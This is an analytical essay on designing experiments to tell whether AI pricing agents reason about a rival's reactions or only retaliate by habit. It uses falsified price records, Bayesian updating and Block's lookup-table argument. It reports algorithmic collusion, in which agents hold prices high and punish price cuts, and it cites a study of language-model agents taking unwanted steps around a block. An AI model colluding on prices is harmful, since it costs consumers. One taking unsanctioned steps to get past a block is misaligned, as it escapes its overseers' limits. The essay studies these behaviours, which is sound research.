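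The same approach would work in a pricing experiment. Four copies of an agent would receive the same price history, in which both firms have always charged High. One copy would receive nothing else, one would first write down its own estimate of the rival's rule, one would be told the true rule, and one would be told the rule of a different rival. Suppose the rival plays tit-for-tat, the wrong rule is "always charges High", and δ is 0.9. A planner that believes what it is told should charge High with the true rule and Low with the wrong one. An agent that passes this check but cannot choose well from an informative history can use a model of its rival but cannot infer one.

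The experimenter should also check whether the agent treats the supplied rule as evidence or just obeys it. Suppose an agent starts out 95 percent sure that its rival ignores cuts, because the experimenter has said so, and otherwise believes that the rival plays tit-for-tat. Even a rival that ignores cuts might charge Low by accident in one period out of 20. If the rival charges Low right after a cut, the odds that it ignores cuts fall from 19:1 to 19:20, and a second such response lowers them to 19:400. An agent that still acts on the statement after a dozen of these responses is not updating its estimate.

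### Falsifying the record

A false price record tests inference more directly, because the agent has to draw its own conclusion about the rival. In the simplest version, the experimenter records a price cut that never happened. Suppose both firms have been charging 1.78, and the experimenter changes the rival's last price to 1.54. Agents like those of Fish and colleagues also see their own sales and profits, so the experimenter has to change these too. On Fish and colleagues' scale, the agent's sales in that period should fall from 41.41 units to 24.84 and its profit from 32.30 to 19.37. If these figures stayed the same, a careful agent could notice the mismatch, and an agent that reacts to sales might not respond at all.

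If the agent lowers its price after a false rival cut to 1.54 is added to its record, then the record can trigger the response, but this fits both explanations. Seeing 1.54 may trigger a habit, or the agent may forecast that the rival will stay at that price. Moving the false cut further back in the record is slightly more informative, because a tit-for-tat agent responds only to a cut in the last period. However, a more complicated habit could also depend on older prices.

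A better test leaves the latest prices alone and changes only the evidence of how the rival reacted to earlier cuts. For example, the agent could receive a record of how the rival responded to another seller in the High/Low market. The record would list 48 of that seller's prices, 12 of them cuts to Low, and the rival's next price after each one.

| Record | Rival charged Low after a cut | Rival charged Low after High | All Low prices by the rival |
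|---|---|---|---|
| Rival retaliates | 12 of 12 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 48 |
| Rival's cuts are unrelated | 3 of 12 | 9 of 36 | 12 of 48 |

In the first record, the rival plays tit-for-tat. With δ at 0.9, a planner should stay at High, because doing so is worth 100, while cutting the price once is worth 97.8. In the second record, the rival charges Low a quarter of the time, whatever the other seller does. The planner should then charge Low, which earns an average of 0.75 × 15 + 0.25 × 5 = 12.5 per period, compared with 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8 for High.

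Each firm cuts its price the same number of times in both records, and both records should end with several periods of both firms charging High. An agent that copies the rival's last price, follows the rival's average price or imitates how often the rival cuts has no reason to treat the two records differently. Both should omit the rival's profits, as the earlier record of unanswered cuts did. The agent's notes should be blank or identical in both versions, because notes from its real history might contradict the false record.

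This test does not work on a frozen Q-table, which has no input for events before the last period. For a language model, the experimenter should repeat each version many times and include pairs of records that differ only in irrelevant details, such as period numbering. None of the pricing experiments described so far includes this comparison.

If the agent charges the same price after both records, the experimenter can ask it how the rival would respond to a price cut. A wrong answer suggests that the agent did not infer the rival's rule, while a correct answer suggests that it inferred the rule but did not use it. The experimenter should ask a separate copy of the agent, because asking before the agent sets a price might prompt a forecast it would not otherwise have made.

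## Which results would justify attributing instrumental reasoning

A pricing agent will usually pass some of these tests and fail others. Whether the results justify saying "the agent punishes price cuts" depends on what that phrase means, which can be anything from a dip on a chart to a deliberate plan. The table lists six claims, roughly in order of how much evidence they need.

| Claim | Least evidence needed |
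|---|---|
| Prices are high | Settled prices are above the Nash price, and also above what sellers choosing at random from the same prices would charge |
| The agent reacts to its rival | In two copies of a market that differ only in one price by the rival, the agent's next prices differ |
| The reaction makes cuts unprofitable | Against the frozen agent, even the rival's best complete plan earns no more than keeping its price up |
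| Training selected the reaction for its payoff | Agents with the same amount of practice don't learn the reaction if it earns them nothing |
| The agent uses a changeable model of its rival | New evidence about how the rival reacts changes the agent's next price, with recent prices kept the same |
| The agent chooses prices for their predicted effects | The price moves as a planner's would when either the forecast or the goal changes, in situations absent from training |

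An agent can satisfy a later claim without satisfying the earlier ones. For example, a planner may charge low prices against a stranger, and a language model may forecast its rival without any training in the market. Experimenters should therefore run the harder tests even on an agent that fails an easier one. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes tests for telling excess habit from weak goal-directed control in AI agents. It likewise rates its three criteria separately and never skips one because an agent failed another.

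Even the claim that prices are high needs a baseline. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that two sellers choosing at random from the standard 15 prices earn 0.280 each, a profit gain of 0.50. The gain is positive because most of those prices lie between the Nash and monopoly levels. If the 15 prices are spread evenly around the Nash price, random sellers earn 0.172 each, a profit gain of −0.44. Calvano and colleagues reported a profit gain of 0.85, which is well above the random baseline for their market, but a study with other prices needs its own baseline.

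Den Boer and colleagues ask researchers to test the claim about unprofitable cuts by formally defining a reward-punishment scheme and counting the simulations that satisfy it, instead of relying on average price paths.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso propose that a claim about the mechanism behind learned behavior should survive three checks: comparing the behavior with random policies, testing it outside the training context, and calculating whether it is profitable. Two hand-built grim-trigger tables predict nothing, yet they could pass all three checks if play starts at the high price and the firms are patient. They would cooperate with grim-trigger tables from elsewhere, and neither firm could gain by cutting its price. The checks can therefore show that a reaction deters price cuts, but they cannot establish either of the last two claims in the table.

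To find out whether training selected a reaction for its payoff, an experimenter has to vary the payoff while keeping the amount of practice constant. Tran and Yu forced some price wars into a small language model's training, and the model learned to start them itself. A useful control would force the same price wars on a second model whose rival keeps cheating even when punished. If that model also learned to start price wars, practice would explain the behavior better than profit.

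The amount of practice agents get can strongly affect how much they collude. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents at each of several price-grid sizes, keeping the price range and length of training the same. The average collusion index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.23 with 200. Going from 15 to 200 prices hardly changes the profits at stake, but it increases the number of table entries from 3,375 to 8 million, so each entry is updated far less often.

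### Reading several results together

Retaliation alone is evidence only that the agent reacts to its rival. It does not establish whether the reaction deters the rival, why the agent learned it, or whether the agent expected it to achieve anything.

Retaliation is more informative when it continues despite good evidence that the rival never reacts. Suppose a rival in the logit market charges 1.78 except for brief dips on dates fixed in advance, and the agent has a long record in which its own prices never affected the rival's. If the agent still drops to 1.43 after every dip, it earns 0.319 in that period, although a price of 1.60 would have earned 0.355. This supports conditioned retaliation and counts against a model of the rival that the agent updates with evidence. The habit may still deter other rivals that do respond, and training may have selected it for that reason.

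The High/Low market cannot show whether an agent is making the mistake of punishing a rival that never reacts, because Low is both the punishment and the best reply to such a rival. An agent that keeps charging Low may be doing so only to take customers.

An agent might instead adjust quickly to an unresponsive rival but ignore changes in δ. If it starts undercutting without first testing any cuts of its own, this supports the claim that it uses a model of its rival that it can update, but doesn't show whether it considers what its prices will earn. It may be following a rule such as "undercut anyone who ignores price cuts", which requires an estimate of the rival but no calculation of profit. To check, the experimenter can reduce the profit from charging Low against High from 15 to 8. A planner will return to High, which earns 10, while an agent following the rule will continue to undercut.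 The δ test itself requires a rival that reacts.

The strongest evidence would be an agent that responds correctly to changes in its rival, δ and memory, in situations it did not meet in training. These responses should also interact correctly. For example, the agent should cut its price when δ is lowered against the two-period punisher, but not against the permanent one. These results would support attributing instrumental reasoning to the agent over the range of situations tested.

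Results that justify attributing instrumental reasoning would still leave some doubt about the agent's exact goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) asks how anyone can distinguish a system directed at one goal from one directed at a more finely specified version of it. An agent that maximizes profit and an agent that maximizes profit unless this would start a price war behave alike in most of these tests, because they differ only when starting a price war would be profitable.

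Evidence from inside the agent can help, but it needs interpretation too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combined behavioral tests of an agent with probes, tools that try to read specific information from a model's internal activity. The agent coped well with changes to the task that left its difficulty the same, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals influenced it. Its internal activity held longer-range plans before it reasoned and focused more on the next action afterwards. Whether a probe finds a pricing agent's forecast of its rival could therefore depend on when the experimenter looks, and finding the forecast would not show that it affected the price.

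### How an agent can pass without reasoning

An agent with a broad reflex can pass many tests designed to rule out only a simple one. In the hide-and-seek experiments by Xie and colleagues, one model trained by reinforcement learning scored about 38 out of a possible 50 points as seeker against an opponent that repeated winning moves and changed losing ones. Against GPT-5.4, it scored about −9. Anyone who had tested it only against the first opponent might have concluded that it could model opponents well. Before the test, experimenters can avoid this mistake by writing down the most capable reflex anyone can think of, then choosing situations in which that reflex and a planner would set different prices.

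Language models are also trained on a lot of game theory. A model may recognize a repeated prisoner's dilemma and recall that patient players should cooperate with tit-for-tat. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* describes a good safeguard, which is to measure what someone would forecast from existing text. If that forecast already matches the expected pattern, finding the same pattern in the agent does not help distinguish between explanations.

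In pricing, the experimenter can choose profits for which the textbook answer is wrong. Suppose the profit from undercutting in the High/Low market rises from 15 to 25, the rival plays tit-for-tat and δ is 0.9. Always charging High is still worth 100. But an agent that alternates between Low and High earns 25, 2, 25, 2 and so on, which is worth

(25 + 0.9 × 2)/(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 141

The market is still a prisoner's dilemma in any single period, so an agent that recognizes the game and recalls the usual advice will charge High and miss the better plan.

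A prompt can also reveal what the agent is supposed to infer. Xie and colleagues trained a small model to predict an opponent's moves from the history of play and a description of the opponent's type and settings. When they removed the description, the model's typical error rose from about 11 percentage points to 23. Asking an agent for a forecast can change how it acts. As hider, GPT-5.4 scored 9 more points per 50-round match when it had to write down the opponent's strategy and likely next move before acting.

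Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, as white against one and black against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game, so they are in effect playing each other, and Jones appears brilliant because of their moves. Similarly, if a prompt says that the rival never retaliates and that undercutting is safe, a low price may reflect the experimenter's reasoning rather than the agent's. Providing only the raw record avoids this problem. The experimenter can also give the prompt without the record to a separate model and discard any test in which that model can guess the expected price.

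### How a reasoning agent can fail

The simplest reason for a false negative is that the agent has a cautious prior, such as a belief that the rival probably plays grim trigger. Showing the agent the record described earlier, in which another seller's price cuts went unanswered, remedies this.

If the agent may have a wrong model of its rival, the experimenter can tell it the rival's true rule and see whether it then sets the correct price.

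A shorter problem can help show whether an agent fails because it plans poorly. Suppose the market will close after two more periods, the rival plays tit-for-tat and both firms have just charged High. With δ at 0.9, charging High and then Low earns 10 + 0.9 × 15 = 23.5, while charging Low twice earns 19.5. An agent that solves this problem but fails when the market has no end probably has trouble looking far ahead.

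The answer format can also hide an agent's ability to plan. When Xie and colleagues required Qwen2.5-32B to write an analysis before each move, it scored about 27 points less per match as seeker against the opponent that repeated winning moves. The two sets of runs differed in other ways, so the format may not explain the whole drop. Experimenters should still try at least two formats before concluding that an agent cannot plan.

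Finally, an agent may punish an unresponsive rival because another seller is watching. In the version of the High/Low market with the extra Floor price, an agent facing a rival at High earns 15 from Low and 3 from Floor, so charging Floor once costs it 12. Suppose the watching seller is in a second market and, unless deterred, will start a permanent price war there, reducing the agent's profit in that market from 10 to 5 in every period from the next one on. With δ at 0.9, preventing the war is worth 0.9 × 5/(1 − 0.9) = 45, so the punishment is worthwhile if it raises the chance of preventing the war by more than 12/45, or about 27 percentage points. If the experimenter removes this motive by telling the agent that no other seller will ever see its prices, a planner should stop punishing.

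With enough of these explanations, an experimenter could excuse any failure. Dennett (1981) discusses a similar danger in *True Believers*. He describes the intentional stance, a strategy of treating something as a rational agent, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predicting that it will act on them. Someone could apply this strategy to the lectern in his lecture room by saying that it believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but everyone already knew that, and the beliefs and desires were chosen to fit.

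Saying that an agent failed because it feared a hidden punisher can be just as uninformative. Dennett starts by attributing to a system the relevant true beliefs that its experience has made available, and he requires a special account of how any false belief arose. An experimenter who attributes a failure to a false belief should therefore say what in the prompt or history could have produced it, then predict what the agent will do once that source is removed. If the agent still fails, the experimenter should reject the explanation.

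### The lookup-table objection

A skeptic can object that no set of test results, however impressive, proves that an agent predicts anything. Applied to pricing, the argument has four premises:

1. Any test contains a finite number of situations, and each has a finite number of possible prices.
2. Someone could therefore store a suitable price for every situation in advance.
3. A machine that looked up those prices would pass every test that a reasoning agent passes.
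4. Such a machine would not predict the effect of its price when it chose.

It follows that passing the tests is not enough for instrumental reasoning.

Block argues that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. His example is a machine built to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so a large team could in principle list all the sensible ones, perhaps by writing the replies Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The machine would find a listed conversation that matched the exchange so far and type the next line. It could answer anything sensibly, but Block says it would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it showed would belong to the programmers.

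Block's argument is sound as a point about logical proof, and a frozen Q-table is a small real example of the kind of machine he describes. But researchers studying pricing agents need only evidence, and they can make premise 3 very unlikely to hold for the agent they are testing. They do this by publishing a planner's price for each situation before the test (preregistration). They should also fix the agent's version before drawing the situations at random.

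Suppose there are 10,000 combinations of rival, δ, profits and notes, and a planner should charge High in half of them and Low in the other half. A machine that has stored the correct price for half the combinations and guesses the rest will be right 75 percent of the time. Its chance of being right in all 20 of 20 randomly drawn combinations is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent. If it has stored nine-tenths of the answers, that chance is 36 percent, and it takes about 100 combinations to bring it below 1 percent. A machine that has stored all 10,000 answers would always pass, so the experimenter should also use values that nobody could have listed beforehand, such as newly invented rivals and unusual profits.

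In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) defends the Turing test on similar grounds. He grants that passing it cannot logically prove a general ability, but argues that a random sample of questions can provide statistical proof with a known chance of error. By his calculation, a machine that can answer at most half of all possible questions has about a 1 in 500 chance of getting more than 75 out of 100 right.

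A complete table would also need too much storage. If it reacted to both firms' last ten prices, it would need 225¹⁰ rows, or about 3 × 10²³. For a history of 100 periods, like the one Fish and colleagues' agents receive, it would need about 10²³⁵. *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) calculates how long physical limits would let Block's machine keep up a spoken conversation. The limit is about 27 seconds under a very generous estimate of how much information space can hold, and less than 6 seconds with a more realistic storage density and a radius of one mile.

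Block anticipates the storage problem and replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. He also discusses a revised definition, which he credits to Dennett, under which a system is intelligent only if it responds sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block answers that this concedes his main point, since the definition now refers to the system's internal processing. A pricing researcher can accept that, because these tests use behavior to learn about internal processing, and the lack of room for a complete table is part of the evidence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behavior, rather than its processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

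If a complete table is ruled out, the agent must be using something more compact, but this could still be a good set of rules of thumb. The case for prediction grows stronger as the tests become more varied and as it becomes harder to find a simple rule that gives the right prices without working out their effects. Dennett makes a related argument that brains must use a compact, extendable way of representing things, because they are finite but can learn new behaviors almost without limit. He considers it a reasonable but unproven hypothesis that this way of representing things resembles a language.

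Dennett also argues against dismissing an agent just because someone can read its entire program. He imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. They would still miss a real pattern, since people can place the same order for shares in countless physically different ways, with the same effect on the market. Similarly, we can look up all 225 of a Q-table's replies, but that does not prove that the table has no model of its rival. A better reason to doubt that it has one is that treating the table as a well-informed planner leads to bad predictions. For instance, such a planner would not miss the 17.5 percent profit gain that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found available on average.

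### How far a result should change the odds

An experimenter can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a result should change their mind. Suppose they start with a probability of 0.10 that an agent uses instrumental reasoning and 0.90 that it uses conditioned retaliation, and ignore other explanations. The size of the change then depends on how likely the result is under each explanation.

If a price drop after a forced cut has a probability of 0.9 under both explanations, seeing one leaves the probability of instrumental reasoning at 0.10. Now suppose the agent undercuts a rival after reading a record of unanswered cuts, and this has a probability of 0.7 under instrumental reasoning and 0.1 under conditioned retaliation. The new probability is

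(0.10 × 0.7)/(0.10 × 0.7 + 0.90 × 0.1) = 0.07/0.16 ≈ 0.44

This is a large increase, but conditioned retaliation is still slightly more likely. If the agent fails the same test, the probability of instrumental reasoning falls to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.81), or about 0.04. Failing a test with more false negatives would lower it less.

The best source for the 0.1 pass rate is a trial on agents known not to predict. If 5 out of 50 such agents pass, the estimated rate is 0.1, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.03 to 0.22. As the rate rises across that interval, the updated probability of instrumental reasoning falls from about 0.70 to 0.26. The estimate also depends on which agents are tested, since a trial on fifty hand-built reflex agents doesn't measure how often a language model passes by remembering a textbook.

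A second result with the same probabilities would raise 0.44 to about 0.84, but only if the two results are independent under each explanation. Suppose all the false passes come from models that recall the same textbook answer, and that this answer happens to be correct in both tests. A model that passes the first test by recall will then also pass the second, so the chance of passing both without reasoning is 0.1 instead of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If reasoning agents pass each test independently, their chance of passing both is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the probability of instrumental reasoning becomes

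(0.10 × 0.49)/(0.10 × 0.49 + 0.90 × 0.1) ≈ 0.35

The second pass lowers the probability that the agent is reasoning from 0.44, because an agent relying on recall is certain to pass again, while a reasoning agent has only a 70 percent chance. If reasoning agents that pass the first test always pass the second, the probability stays at 0.44. Treating the results as independent gives 0.84, which is far too high in either case. A better second test would use a market where the textbook answer is wrong, such as the one where alternating beats cooperation.

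Changing two things at once can also create a confound. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) compares matched versions of the same scenario to test how often language-model agents take unwanted steps because those steps help complete a task. One version both blocks the official way to finish and provides the means to get around the block, so its effect can be attributed only to the two changes together. *Instrumental Choices* concludes that the models are sensitive to whether a step is useful, but that the matched versions do not rule out every other cause. A pricing test that introduced a new rival and a new prompt style together would have the same weakness, and using that prompt style for every new rival would confound every result.

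Repeating one prompt a hundred times measures the agent's response to that prompt more precisely, but a misleading phrase in it will affect all hundred answers.
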